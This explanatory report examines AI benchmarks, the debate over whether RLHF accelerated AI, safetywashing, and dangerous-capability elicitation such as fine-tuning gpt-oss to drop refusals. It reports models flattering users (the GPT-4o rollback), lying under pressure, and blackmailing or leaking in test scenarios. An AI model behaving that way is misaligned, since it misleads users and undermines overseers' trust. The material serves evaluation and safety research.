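Even the same model in the same software can perform differently at different settings. LeMagIT's *Claude Fable 5.2 est toujours plus performant…et encore très cher* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 stands out only at high effort, where it is very expensive, and does less well at medium and low effort. O'Shei's *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (2026) reports that the model took an average of 45 minutes and $26.54 per task to lead the ranking by the testing company Artificial Analysis. It also took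 more than four minutes to begin an answer.

O'Shei considers this acceptable for work that can run overnight, such as searching legal documents, but too slow for someone waiting at a screen. For the checkout bug, a 45-minute wait might not matter if the programmer had something else to do. The cost would matter more if the shop wanted 64 attempts, which would come to about $1,700 at that price.

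### When users prefer a worse answer

Asking users what they like avoids the artificial tasks of a benchmark, but their approval can mislead too. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, which was then ChatGPT's default model. It began withdrawing the update three days later because the model had started to flatter people and agree with them too readily, even when they were angry or about to do something rash.

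According to OpenAI, the update had done well in the company's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it first seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery and decided to release the update. OpenAI had also added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and believed that this had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

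A person who asks whether a business plan is sound may prefer praise to a warning and give the praise a thumbs-up. The warning might be far more useful, but this becomes clear only months later, when nobody is rating the answer. When people reward flattery, training on their immediate approval makes it more common, and comparing versions of a model by the same kind of approval will not reveal the problem. InstructGPT's high preference ratings came from hired judges, who had less reason to enjoy flattery but could not see what happened after a customer used an answer.

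Users' opinions can be similarly misleading. In the METR trial, programmers believed that AI had made them faster when it had made them slower, so a survey would have been wrong about the product's most important effect. A better measure would record outcomes such as how long the work took and how much of it someone later had to redo.

### How closely do scores and work move together?

Benchmarks have been a useful guide to progress despite these problems. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) introduces Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist who has written a book about benchmarks. Hardt calls them "the mistake that made machine learning" and considers them fundamentally broken but fixable. He has also studied why they have still driven progress.

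One possible reason is that a test can rank models correctly even when its scores are too high. The AI reviewers in the Remote Labor Index did this, and so did Epoch's index of benchmark scores, to some extent. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on that index and Fable 5.1 scored 164, the two highest scores. The same two models led when Epoch tested models on its own work, though neither met the required standard.

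An overall ranking can still mislead a buyer with a particular job in mind. Astra led the overall index and set a record in mathematics, but Fable 5.1 beat it in software engineering, by 167 points to 164. Some differences matter only for difficult work. Fable 5.2 completed about twice as many freelance projects as Opus 5.5, but Mowshowitz considers it not noticeably better for most everyday purposes. If both models already answer ordinary questions well, most users won't notice the difference that a harder test measures.

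Scores and performance on real work have clearly risen together over time. The best result on the Remote Labor Index rose to more than 16 times its earlier level in 13 months, while models also improved on conventional benchmarks. In METR's study of code review, newer models generally produced more patches that passed the tests and more that maintainers would accept. The share accepted seemed to grow about 10 percentage points a year more slowly than the share that passed. But this estimate came from only five models, and the difference was no longer statistically significant when METR included only those that led the field when released.

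There is also evidence that AI is speeding up AI development. METR found in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate (uncertainty range 1.5 to 2.8), and judged that help from AI probably explained most of the acceleration. As The Rundown AI notes, this was not a controlled experiment, and the gains may not carry over to research with less clear goals. METR also measured AI's usefulness by the benchmark scores of the models that AI helped build, so its assessment shares some of those benchmarks' weaknesses.

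A model may also become useful for a task more suddenly than its benchmark scores improve. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task from its test because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart at the first attempt. Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. Earlier improvements in chart quality had saved little time because the charts still usually needed correction.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue that such changes in people and organisations, more than AI's capabilities, will determine how quickly AI affects society. They expect capabilities to keep improving fast but see a "growing chasm" between tasks with easily verified results and open-ended tasks. Epoch's tests fit this view, since the models did worst where the work required judgement.

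The Remote Labor Index fits the idea of a chasm between open-ended work and mathematics or programming less well. Many of its projects are open-ended and people judge the results, yet the best score has risen from 2.5% to 41.3%. Performance on open-ended work can therefore improve very quickly, even if it remains behind. The argument about organisations does not depend on this gap, however. A company that receives acceptable work from an agent two times in five still has to decide who checks the work, who is responsible for mistakes and which jobs to hand over, and it would still have to decide these things if the benchmark score were higher.

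## Is research that makes AI more useful bad for safety?

Useful AI products attract money, and developers spend much of that money on stronger models. Safety research can therefore speed up AI development by accident if its methods also make better products. Researchers use the term "capability externality" for cases where safety research unintentionally advances AI capability or speeds up AI development. RLHF is the best-known example. In early 2023, Paul Christiano estimated that OpenAI's release of ChatGPT would make advanced AI arrive one to four weeks sooner, while Oliver Habryka estimated eight to sixteen weeks.

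### Why Christiano defended RLHF

Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020, but did not expect it to be enough to make very capable AI safe. RLHF can fail when people can't judge an action's consequences, or when a model behaves well only until it is powerful enough to misbehave. Christiano thought researchers would learn more about these problems by building a basic version than by theorising. He also hoped to try more ambitious methods, which would need many of the same parts as RLHF.

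By January 2023, critics were arguing that RLHF research had made AI more profitable and so brought dangerous systems closer. Christiano answered that RLHF still mattered little to revenue, because training on good example answers worked nearly as well. He expected it to matter more in time, but thought companies would have adopted it by then anyway. He also argued that RLHF does not raise the abilities most relevant to risk, and affects risk only indirectly, by making AI more useful. He compared keeping AI bad at doing what people want, in order to slow its development, to keeping the tax system painful so that voters will oppose new taxes.

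Withholding RLHF could also let hidden ability build up, which Christiano called an "overhang". If base models improved for several years while nobody turned them into good assistants, investors would see little progress and spend little. Once one company released a good assistant, everyone would discover years of progress at once, and spending would rise very fast from a low level. Christiano expected most useful safety work to happen when researchers could study systems close to posing a risk, and such a jump would leave them less time for that work.

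This argument is strongest if fine-tuning mainly brings out abilities from pretraining, because those abilities remain in the base model whether or not anyone uses them. It is weaker for training that creates abilities, because withholding that training leaves fewer unused abilities to bring out later. The argument also assumes that pretraining would continue at about the same pace without revenue from successful products. Christiano claimed only that the overhang would cancel most of the benefit of a delay.

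### How Habryka reached $10 billion

Habryka replied that RLHF had removed an obstacle to commercial use. Companies had struggled to stop earlier chatbots from saying offensive things, and Habryka thought RLHF gave them much finer control than example answers could. Habryka credited RLHF with most of ChatGPT's success and argued that ChatGPT had raised OpenAI's value, started a race between Google and Microsoft, and done as much for AI research as about $10 billion of extra investment.

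Christiano found the figure unreasonable. If one product release deserved that much credit, he argued, then the effects of OpenAI's existence, Google's decisions, better chips and every other cause would add up to far more than the actual variation in investment. Habryka then set out the guesses behind the estimate:

| Quantity | Habryka's guess for 2023 |
|---|---|
| Total investment in AI | $200–500 billion |
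| Variation from year to year (about half the total) | $100–250 billion |
| Variation due to products such as ChatGPT (about half of that) | $50–125 billion |
| ChatGPT's effect | $10 billion |

By these figures, ChatGPT accounted for 8% to 20% of the variation due to products, and 2% to 5% of total investment. Christiano had not realised that Habryka was counting so much of the big technology companies' internal spending. He said he was probably happy to agree with an increase of 2% to 5%.

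Christiano also pointed out a statistical argument in Habryka's favour. When causes are independent, their combined variance is the sum of their individual variances, and each variance is the square of that cause's typical effect. If AI investment typically varies by $100 billion, a hundred independent causes could each move it by $10 billion in either direction, because 100 × 10² equals 100². A $10 billion effect would then explain only 1% of the variance, leaving plenty of room for other causes.

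The total was a guess, and another commenter thought it was too high. If a company invested $50 billion in AI in a year, and spent $2 on equipment for every $1 on salaries averaging $300,000, it would be paying about 55,000 people to work on AI, but the companies in question employed only 100,000 to 200,000 people each. The commenter guessed that all the big companies together had invested about $50 billion. Adding Habryka's $100 billion for start-ups and other new organisations would give $150 billion and raise ChatGPT's share to nearly 7%.

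### From dollars to weeks

Christiano guessed that 2% to 5% more investment would bring forward artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most intellectual work) by one or two weeks. If the extra spending lasted only one year, he expected it to speed up AGI by less than a week.

He did not show a calculation, but a rough one gives a similar answer. In another discussion, Christiano guessed that 10% more people working on AI capabilities would speed up progress by about 3%, because researchers get in each other's way and progress also depends on computing power. If money has the same effect, 2% to 5% more of it would speed up a year's progress by 0.6% to 1.5%, saving between two and six days.

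After accounting for other factors, Christiano estimated one to four weeks for the release of ChatGPT. Habryka estimated eight to sixteen weeks, mainly because he made different assumptions about replaceability, where the money went, and competition.

*Replaceability* concerns what would have happened without ChatGPT. Christiano thought the surprise would probably have come with GPT-4 at the latest, and OpenAI released that model in March 2023, about three and a half months after ChatGPT. Suppose ChatGPT led investors to spend an extra $10 billion a year, and GPT-4 would have had the same effect. In that case, ChatGPT added only about $3 billion, because the extra spending started three and a half months earlier. Christiano suggested asking how much spending the release had moved forward, and by how long, instead of how much it had created.

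Habryka doubted that someone else would soon have done the same work. Anthropic was the only other laboratory focused on capabilities that had set up its own RLHF training, and many of its staff had come from OpenAI. Christiano replied that John Schulman's team would have built something equally good. Habryka objected that Schulman also cared about safety, and might have chosen not to build it if people had argued forcefully that RLHF would speed up commercial use.

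The effect also depends on how much of the money reaches frontier research. A company that uses an existing model to summarise legal documents does little to bring forward more advanced AI. Habryka guessed that a dollar spent on such applications speeds up progress only a tenth as much as a dollar spent on building general AI, and that the money ChatGPT attracted was three to five times as harmful as average AI spending. Multiplying Christiano's 1 to 4 weeks by 3 to 5 gives 3 to 20 weeks, so this assumption could explain the whole disagreement.

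*Race effects* are the hardest to estimate. Habryka thought there was a small chance that ChatGPT had made competition much more intense. He worried that Google and Microsoft would be less careful than the existing AI laboratories and would make regulation harder. Another commenter thought the two companies might welcome regulation, because large companies can afford to comply and smaller rivals often can't. Sudden breakthroughs might also make the public more willing to support regulation.

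Estimates of race effects can become very large. A forum user later guessed that Anthropic's existence alone had brought advanced AI forward by three to five months, by pressing OpenAI to release new features sooner. The user based this guess on a few product launches, and nobody can observe what OpenAI would have done without a competitor.

These estimates are for ChatGPT as a whole, so the case against RLHF also depends on how much of ChatGPT's effect came from RLHF. Habryka attributed at least half to it, which would be four to eight weeks. Christiano thought supervised training could have done nearly as well, which would make RLHF's share very small. He guessed that his own work at OpenAI, including some early training of language models, had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent over those years. At 0.3%, four years of work would have brought progress forward by about four days.

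### What later growth can settle

Investment in AI and the number of people using it have grown enormously since this exchange. Habryka raised the estimate of ChatGPT's impact by half after UBS reported how quickly it was gaining users. But fast growth does not show that Habryka was right, because Christiano also expected people to react strongly once they saw what language models could do. They disagreed about whether that reaction would have come a few months later without ChatGPT, and we can't observe how much people would have invested if OpenAI had held ChatGPT back.

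Later company accounts can help test some of the assumptions by showing whether the total for 2023 was closer to $150 billion or $500 billion, and how much of the new money went into training large models. If most of it did, Habryka's multiplier of three to five looks more reasonable. If growth continued for years, it is less plausible to treat the extra money as a single year's increase. These figures would not separate the effect of RLHF from the effects of the free chat window or the better underlying model.

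Even if people agreed on how many weeks RLHF sped up AI development, they could still disagree about whether developing it was a mistake. Christiano did not think a week's acceleration did much harm, because in 2018 people were doing little in any given week to reduce the risks of AI. He weighed that harm against the value of having a working method to study, but admitted that this value had turned out lower than expected, since much of the follow-up research did not work until models were about 100 times as large as he had planned for. He thought the most compelling argument against RLHF's impact was that safety researchers could have waited for someone else to develop it and worked on other problems in the meantime.

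### Confusing usefulness with danger, or with pace

Treating every gain in usefulness as a gain in dangerous ability leads people to reject sound safety work. Suppose fine-tuning teaches a model to disclose when it has not tested a patch it wrote. Programmers can now trust its reports and check its work faster, so the product is more useful and will probably sell better. But the model has not become better at finding security flaws or deceiving anyone. Developers who refuse to train it this way would give up a safety improvement only to keep their product slightly less popular.

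A method can speed up AI development even if it leaves every benchmark score unchanged. RLHF barely changed GPT-4's average exam score, but a method like this can help turn a model into a product that attracts billions of dollars. Companies can spend that money on the next round of pretraining, which does raise capability. Nobody could then tell from the new model's scores how much the earlier method had contributed to its funding.

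Researchers also can't assume that companies are already working on everything with great commercial value. Habryka recalled Christiano arguing before ChatGPT that RLHF was probably not a commercial bottleneck, because otherwise more people focused on capabilities would have worked on it, though Habryka said this memory might be wrong. Even so, ChatGPT surprised OpenAI's own staff, so companies' earlier lack of interest was a poor guide to how much a conversational product would be worth.

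### Should safety researchers avoid capability externalities?

Some researchers conclude from cases like this that safety research should avoid advancing capabilities at all. Christiano debated this view with another researcher soon after ChatGPT came out.

The other researcher wanted safety work to have as little measurable effect on general capabilities as possible. In computer vision, one can check this by measuring accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, because that accuracy predicts performance on many other tasks. Training a vision model to resist deliberately misleading images lowers its ImageNet accuracy, so research on this training meets the standard. If the training ever became the best way to raise accuracy, people working on capabilities would take it up, and safety researchers should then move to something else.

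Christiano answered that progress in safety should count against any acceleration it causes:

value = safety progress − X × acceleration

X is how many units of safety progress one would give up to avoid one unit of acceleration. Suppose two projects take the same effort. The first produces 1 unit of safety progress and no acceleration, and the second produces 10 units of safety progress and 1 unit of acceleration. The second is better whenever X is less than 9, but someone following a rule against all externalities would always choose the first.

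His opponent agreed that the balance is what matters, but doubted that researchers could judge it fairly. Researchers are often unsure of the effects, work for companies that profit from stronger models, and can talk themselves into almost any project. A simple rule may therefore give better results than a calculation, even if an unbiased person would do better by calculating.

The worry that making AI more useful is bad for safety is reasonable, but whether it applies depends heavily on what counts as a capability. Christiano pointed out that confident false statements were a major obstacle to selling AI, so research on honesty could be worth a great deal to companies. His opponent replied that commercial value is different from general capability, and divided truthfulness into accuracy, calibration and honesty. Accuracy means having correct beliefs, and improving it advances capability.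 Calibration means stating beliefs with the right confidence, and honesty means reporting them as they are. Improving calibration and honesty can make a model safer without teaching it anything new about the world.

Christiano also doubted that the total effect was large. He guessed that if 10% of AI researchers worked on safety and ignored externalities, they would speed up overall progress by less than 1%. Over ten years, 1% is about five weeks. He thought people concerned about safety had sped up AI much more by helping to train large models such as GPT-3, which they did on purpose. He was therefore more sympathetic to a narrower rule, that researchers should not build stronger models merely to study safety problems sooner. That work can wait until the models exist anyway, whereas a permanent ban on research with externalities would rule out whole areas of safety research.

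He also blamed hype more than the research itself. Anthropic had trained a very similar chatbot well before ChatGPT and used it for research without publicizing it. A laboratory can therefore study a useful method without starting a race if it is willing to give up the publicity.

### Critch's argument

Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, argued in a 2024 essay that advances in safety and alignment almost always make advanced AI arrive sooner, because companies immediately use any method that makes AI do what people want. Such methods help them release products faster and improve the tools their programmers use to build the next model. Better understanding of a model's internal workings helps developers improve it, and a truthful model can give truthful answers to someone building a dangerous one.

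Critch did not conclude that researchers should stop. He expected faster progress to make people safer in some situations, for example by using up spare computing power before a much more capable system could suddenly use it. He advised researchers to work out who will use a new method and for what. The same interpretability tool could have opposite effects on safety depending on whether it is shared with outside inspectors or used only to speed up training.

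Critch's claim that safety work "almost always" speeds up AI is about how often this happens, not how large the effect is. Critch based the claim on years of watching the field and gave no estimates. It is compatible with Christiano's view that the typical effect is tiny, but it undermines the idea that researchers can find a technical field that is harmless no matter what anyone does with it.

### The case for a negative alignment tax

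If safety methods make products better, companies have a selfish reason to use them. A group of alignment researchers argued in 2024 that the field should look for more such methods. They called this gain in performance a "negative alignment tax". They assumed that companies will pursue stronger AI whatever safety researchers do. A method that doesn't reduce performance might still go unused, but companies couldn't ignore one that gave them an advantage.

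Their main example was RLHF, which made models both less toxic and more popular with users. They also cited OpenAI's o1 as evidence that rewarding each step of a model's reasoning, not only the final answer, improves both safety and performance. A commenter pointed out that OpenAI had neither confirmed nor denied training o1 this way.

Critics thought that RLHF does two separate jobs, making a model helpful and making it harmless. They argued that a model trained only for helpfulness should be at least as capable as one also trained for harmlessness. On this view, much of the benefit comes from training that has little to do with safety, and refusals still make the model less useful. Whether alignment training improves performance overall also depends on the measure, since InstructGPT scored lower on public tests but did much better on customers' prompts.

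A fair calculation also has to include what else the money could buy. Suppose a company spends $1 million on a safety method that raises its model's score by 5 points, when the same money spent on ordinary training would have raised it by 8. The model's score is then 3 points lower than it would have been with ordinary training.

A more serious objection is that a safety method can improve today's products without making safe advanced AI any easier to build than dangerous advanced AI. One critic gave the example that RLHF can train a model to detect spam accounts, but also to write convincing spam, which is probably easier. RLHF also removes behaviour that people recognise as bad. If some of the worst behaviour looks fine to the people rating it, a pleasant and popular assistant may give false reassurance.

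The group accepted that RLHF is imperfect and may not work on much stronger systems, and that companies could present ordinary capability gains as safety improvements. Their argument is therefore mostly about methods nobody has found yet. It gives a good reason to prefer the safety method companies will want to use when two are equally effective, but not to treat a method's popularity as evidence that it is safe.

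### Safety benchmarks that track capability

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tested how often a higher safety score simply reflects a more capable model. They recorded the scores of 26 chat models on a dozen capability benchmarks in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores that varies most across the models. This combination captured about 71% of the variation, so they used it as an overall capability score.

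For each safety benchmark, they ranked the models by safety and by capability and measured how well the two rankings agreed. The result, called a Spearman correlation, is 100% if the rankings are identical, zero if they are unrelated, and −100% if one is the reverse of the other. For comparison, two capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other. Higher scores always mean safer models here:

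| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people tend to prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups equally in decisions | 33.2% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resists prompts designed to get round its refusals | −31.4% |
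| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids unethical behaviour in text adventures | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Does not repeat back the answer a user prefers | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Scores on around half of the safety benchmarks that Ren and colleagues studied were closely correlated with capability. A company could raise those scores just by training a larger model, then advertise the result as progress in safety. Ren and colleagues call this "safetywashing" and think it can also mislead funders, because grant applicants have an incentive to describe capability work in terms of safety.

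More capable models were better at recognising moral considerations but not at acting on them, since they were also more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear. They also scored worse on weapons knowledge, which is less surprising because a model scores well on that measure only by getting questions about dangerous subjects wrong.

Sometimes a benchmark tracks capability only because of how its score is calculated. The Brier score, for example, is the average squared difference between a model's stated confidence and the outcome, so lower is better. Suppose one model says it is 60% sure of every answer and is right 60% of the time, while another says 90% and is right 90% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the first scores 0.24 and the second scores 0.09, only because the second knows more. In the experiment, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while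 a measure of calibration error alone had a 20.1% correlation.

Ren and colleagues recommend that every new safety benchmark be published with its correlation with capability, and that developers claim progress in safety only when safety scores improve by more than capability gains would explain. They also suggest that safety researchers leave aside problems that will probably go away as models get larger, and work on those that will remain or get worse.

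A benchmark with a high correlation can still show whether a training method helps, if researchers apply the method to one model and compare the results before and after. Ren and colleagues accept this but doubt that people will stick to such comparisons once a benchmark becomes popular. Comparing different models mixes capability with other influences, because a company that can afford a larger model may also spend more on safety training.

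The paper goes further and calls alignment theory, which reasons from broad risks down to research problems, counterproductive as a guide to AI safety research. Its results do not support a claim that strong. They show that existing benchmarks are poor at isolating the failures that theorists worry about, such as a model that behaves well only under supervision, but those failures could still be real.

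### Does a more capable model become safer?

Most later studies find that safety does not improve automatically with capability, but the direction of the relationship varies. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) separated honesty from accuracy by testing whether models would lie under pressure. Larger models had more accurate beliefs but were no more honest. *PropensityBench* (2025) found a correlation of about 0.10, on a scale from −1 to 1, between a model's general quality and its safety.

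*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined four safety benchmarks for agents on up to 22 models. Models that scored higher on general knowledge completed more ordinary tasks (a correlation of +0.60). They also did worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios (−0.44), but that correlation shrank to −0.16 when the researchers tested 40 models. An apparent trade-off between two of the safety benchmarks disappeared when they increased the sample from 7 models to 18. The correlations in *Safetywashing* came from only 26 chat models, so some of them might also change with a larger sample.

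Wang and colleagues also found a flaw in the scoring of R-Judge, one of the four benchmarks. R-Judge tests whether models can tell if records of an agent's actions are unsafe, and 52.7% of the records are. Its headline score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records a model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. A model that always answers "unsafe" gets 2 × 0.527 / (1 + 0.527), or 0.69, which is higher than the scores of 5 of the 21 real models. F1 correlated strongly with general knowledge (+0.76 with one test), while the share of harmless records a model correctly recognised hardly did (+0.16). A developer could therefore report either that safety rises with capability or that it doesn't, depending on which of these measures they chose.

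Capability can also raise a safety score without making a model more careful. *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (2026) studied plans that language models made for robots. The share of safe plans was roughly the share a robot could carry out multiplied by a measure of the model's safety awareness. If a larger model raised the share of plans a robot could carry out from 40% to 80% while its safety awareness stayed at 50%, its safety score would double from 20% to 40%. Among 18 open models, safety awareness improved with size about a sixth as fast as planning ability.

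Newer models do not all follow the pattern that Ren and colleagues found for flattery. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) reports that Google's larger Gemini 2.5 model was more sycophantic than the smaller one (1.94 against 1.71, where lower is better), but that the larger Gemini 3.0 model was slightly less sycophantic than the smaller one (1.46 against 1.53). A problem that gets worse with scale in one generation may therefore not get worse with scale in the next, perhaps because developers have started training against it.

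Other problems have hardly changed. In *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), a benchmark on human rights in everyday situations, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but 0.09 points lower on avoiding harm. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) reviews research on many such properties and reports that some improve with scale, some worsen, and many stay flat or give mixed results.

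Even a well-chosen safety benchmark may not give stable scores. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) compared five benchmarks and found that the scoring method affected the results more than the choice of prompts did. If a company changes its scoring method between two models, an apparent gain in safety may come from that change rather than from better safety training or greater capability.

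## Which version of a model should safety decisions rest on?

A safety test covers one version of a model, used with particular software and a limited number of attempts. People who later misuse the model may have better software, make more attempts or use a different version. If fine-tuning mostly brings out existing ability, a weak or overcautious product can be built on a dangerous model, so developers should test the strongest version that a plausible attacker could make. If fine-tuning can also add ability, even that test no longer applies once someone trains the model further.

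A test can accurately measure how a released model behaves but give almost no indication of what someone could get from the model after changing it. OpenAI's *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) reports that the company's gpt-oss model, which anyone can download, scored zero on a set of written questions about biological threats because it refused to answer them. A copy that OpenAI had fine-tuned to comply, and to be as good as possible at biology, scored above the human expert baseline of about 20%.

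Getting a model to show what it can do is called elicitation. The UK government's AI Security Institute, in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, argues that testers need to examine models at the upper limit of their abilities, and that prompts and tools can raise that limit after training has ended. How far testers should go depends on who could get hold of the model:

| Who has access | What they can change | Version to test |
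|---|---|---|
| Customers of a chat product | Prompts and number of attempts | The product, with many attempts |
| Companies that build on the model | Also tools and software, and sometimes the weights through a fine-tuning service | A version with similar tools and training |
| Anyone, if the weights are public | Everything | A version fine-tuned for the dangerous task |
| The developer's staff, or a thief who copies the weights | Everything, possibly before release | The strongest internal version, with the fewest safeguards |

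### What companies report testing

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers risks of severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It sets capability thresholds called High and Critical. A model reaches High in biology if it could give novices meaningful extra help creating known biological threats. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on that version, the framework treats the result of any one round of elicitation as a lower bound on the model's capability. On this reading, a low score shows only that the testers did not get more out of the model.

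OpenAI has since added a *Frontier Governance Framework*, which summarises its practices for the EU, but it still uses the older Preparedness Framework. In August 2026, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported that the company was preparing another version of the Preparedness Framework.

Companies' practices varied widely in late 2025. *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), from the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, compared what eight companies had reported about their elicitation methods. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic reported using tools, extra computing, repeated prompting and, in tests related to weapons, "helpful-only" versions, which lack the usual training to refuse. OpenAI also reported using helpful-only versions of GPT-5, but did not specify in which tests. Google DeepMind gave Gemini 2.5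 Pro tools and up to 50 attempts at some tasks, but the comparison lists no fine-tuned version. It found no mention of elicitation methods for the other five companies (Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba).

Testing a helpful-only version keeps refusals from hiding what a model can do, but that version may still be far weaker than the strongest one someone could make. If a model is poor at a dangerous task because it has had little training on it, removing its refusals won't show how good it could become with more training.

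### What the EU rules require

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk". It presumes such a risk when a model's training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic calculations). Companies can show they meet these duties by following the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) or by some other adequate means.

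The code's safety chapter lists fine-tuning, along with tools, scaffolds and extra computing, as ways to avoid underestimating a model. Testers must be at least as skilled at drawing out the model's capabilities as the people who might misuse it, and must also match the way customers are likely to use it. They should have access to the version with the fewest safeguards. The code suggests at least 20 business days for most tests, and says companies should leave a safety margin in case the testers missed something or the model improves later.

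It also covers test results that go out of date. Before releasing a model, a company must send the EU's AI Office a report on the model's risks. Further post-training, new tools and more computing power per answer can all be grounds for updating that report. If the company deliberately makes a change that requires an update, it must finish a new risk assessment before releasing the changed model. Even without such changes, it must usually update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months.

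The rules are looser for other companies that fine-tune the model. Under Commission guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the legal provider only if its training uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original (European Commission, *General FAQ*). Even then, its duties cover only the modification. According to the law firm Freshfields, the threshold is meant to indicate a significant change in the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), by the law firm Orrick, notes that the threshold does not apply to the original developer, whose own fine-tuning always counts as part of the same model's lifecycle.

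The amount of compute used in fine-tuning is a poor guide to how much it changes a model. If the original training took 3 × 10^25 operations, another company could use up to 10^25 operations on fine-tuning without becoming a provider. Reinforcement learning that used the same share of pretraining compute as InstructGPT's, under 2%, would take less than 6 × 10^23 operations, far below that limit. Fine-tuning a model to specialise in something dangerous might take even less.

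The threshold still has a reasonable purpose, because thousands of companies make small changes to models and most of those changes are harmless. The guidelines are not legally binding, and the code partly fills the gap by requiring the original developer to consider attacks that use fine-tuning. But this depends heavily on the developer's forecast of what others will do. If the forecast is wrong and the weights are public, the developer can't recall every copy.

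### Should companies train specialised versions for testing?

A former OpenAI employee argues in *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models* that companies should train versions specifically to find out how far a dangerous ability can go, because otherwise they underestimate the risk. According to the post, OpenAI is the only company to have committed to this kind of testing, but there is little public evidence that it consistently follows through.

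One commenter, who helped start work on dangerous-capability tests in 2022, recalled warning then that the tests would be "worse than useless" unless fine-tuning eventually became an important part of them. Colleagues had agreed but planned to start with weaker methods. Nearly three years later, the commenter was surprised that task-specific fine-tuning was still not the norm.

Weak tests could do more harm than no tests if they give decision-makers false confidence. But they are still useful when a model crosses a danger threshold with simple prompts, because the developer then doesn't need to fine-tune the model to show that it can. More intensive elicitation matters most when the model stays below the threshold in the simple test.

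Another commenter pointed out that the most capable version of a model does not yet exist when the company releases the model, because outsiders later build better scaffolds and fine-tuned versions. The post's author largely agreed, but replied that companies sometimes already have specialised versions for internal use and do not seem to test those either. Testing an existing version costs much less than training a new one, so these internal versions would be an obvious place to start.

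To test versions that don't exist yet, a company can state what kind of attacker it is imitating and how much money and skill that attacker has. Testers can then try to build the most capable version such an attacker could make, and others can object if they think the imagined attacker is too weak. The company needs to protect this model carefully, because a successful test creates the kind of model it is worried about. Few companies could afford to do this for every risk and every update, so they would have to choose the abilities where a mistake would be most serious.

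### OpenAI's estimate for gpt-oss

OpenAI ran a test of this kind before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025. Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with technical expertise, strong training software and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but unable to build a comparable model from scratch. They fine-tuned the larger of the two gpt-oss models separately for biology and cybersecurity, and compared the resulting models with others.

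In biology, fine-tuning raised scores substantially on many benchmarks, partly because the model stopped refusing and partly because it became more capable. The fine-tuned model scored one point higher than OpenAI's o3 on one of the company's internal benchmarks and lower on the rest. It was still worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. On outside tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, it did about as well as o3 on average, and roughly 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's R1 with web browsing.

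In cybersecurity, by contrast, fine-tuning produced only a slight improvement on professional-level hacking puzzles, which could have been due to chance. In simulated computer networks, where a model has to carry out a chain of steps, every model scored zero unless it received hints. The original gpt-oss had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Most failures came from general weaknesses as an agent, such as managing time badly or giving up too soon. Repeated attempts would have helped, but Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional set.

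The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI's safety advisory group concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach High capability in either area. Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological capabilities available in public models, but would not significantly advance the frontier. These results contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

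The researchers acknowledged weaknesses in their estimate. Their training sets were fairly small, their scaffolds were simple, and most of the tests measured harmless stand-ins for dangerous work. They did not fine-tune the competing public models, so the comparison understated what those models could do and may have overstated how much gpt-oss added. They also warned against judging each release only by the risk it adds, because small increases could add up to a dangerous level across public models without any single release appearing to matter.

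The estimate covers further fine-tuning by an attacker with a limited budget, but not another large training run by a well-funded developer. A larger run can change a model's abilities substantially. Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, became far better at hacking than Kimi K3, even without the security material. A reassuring result from a small amount of fine-tuning would not have ruled out that improvement.

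### When a high score overstates the danger

Tests can also overestimate a model's danger, because a model can do very well on a test of dangerous knowledge without giving most people much practical help. By 2025, leading models were outperforming experts on several biology benchmarks, and studies found that they also greatly improved novices' scores on written and computer-based tasks.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared novices with access to AI to novices with only the internet. After adjustment for other differences, AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17% across all the benchmarks. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of difficult questions about lab work with viruses, the average rose from 5.1% to 27.7%.

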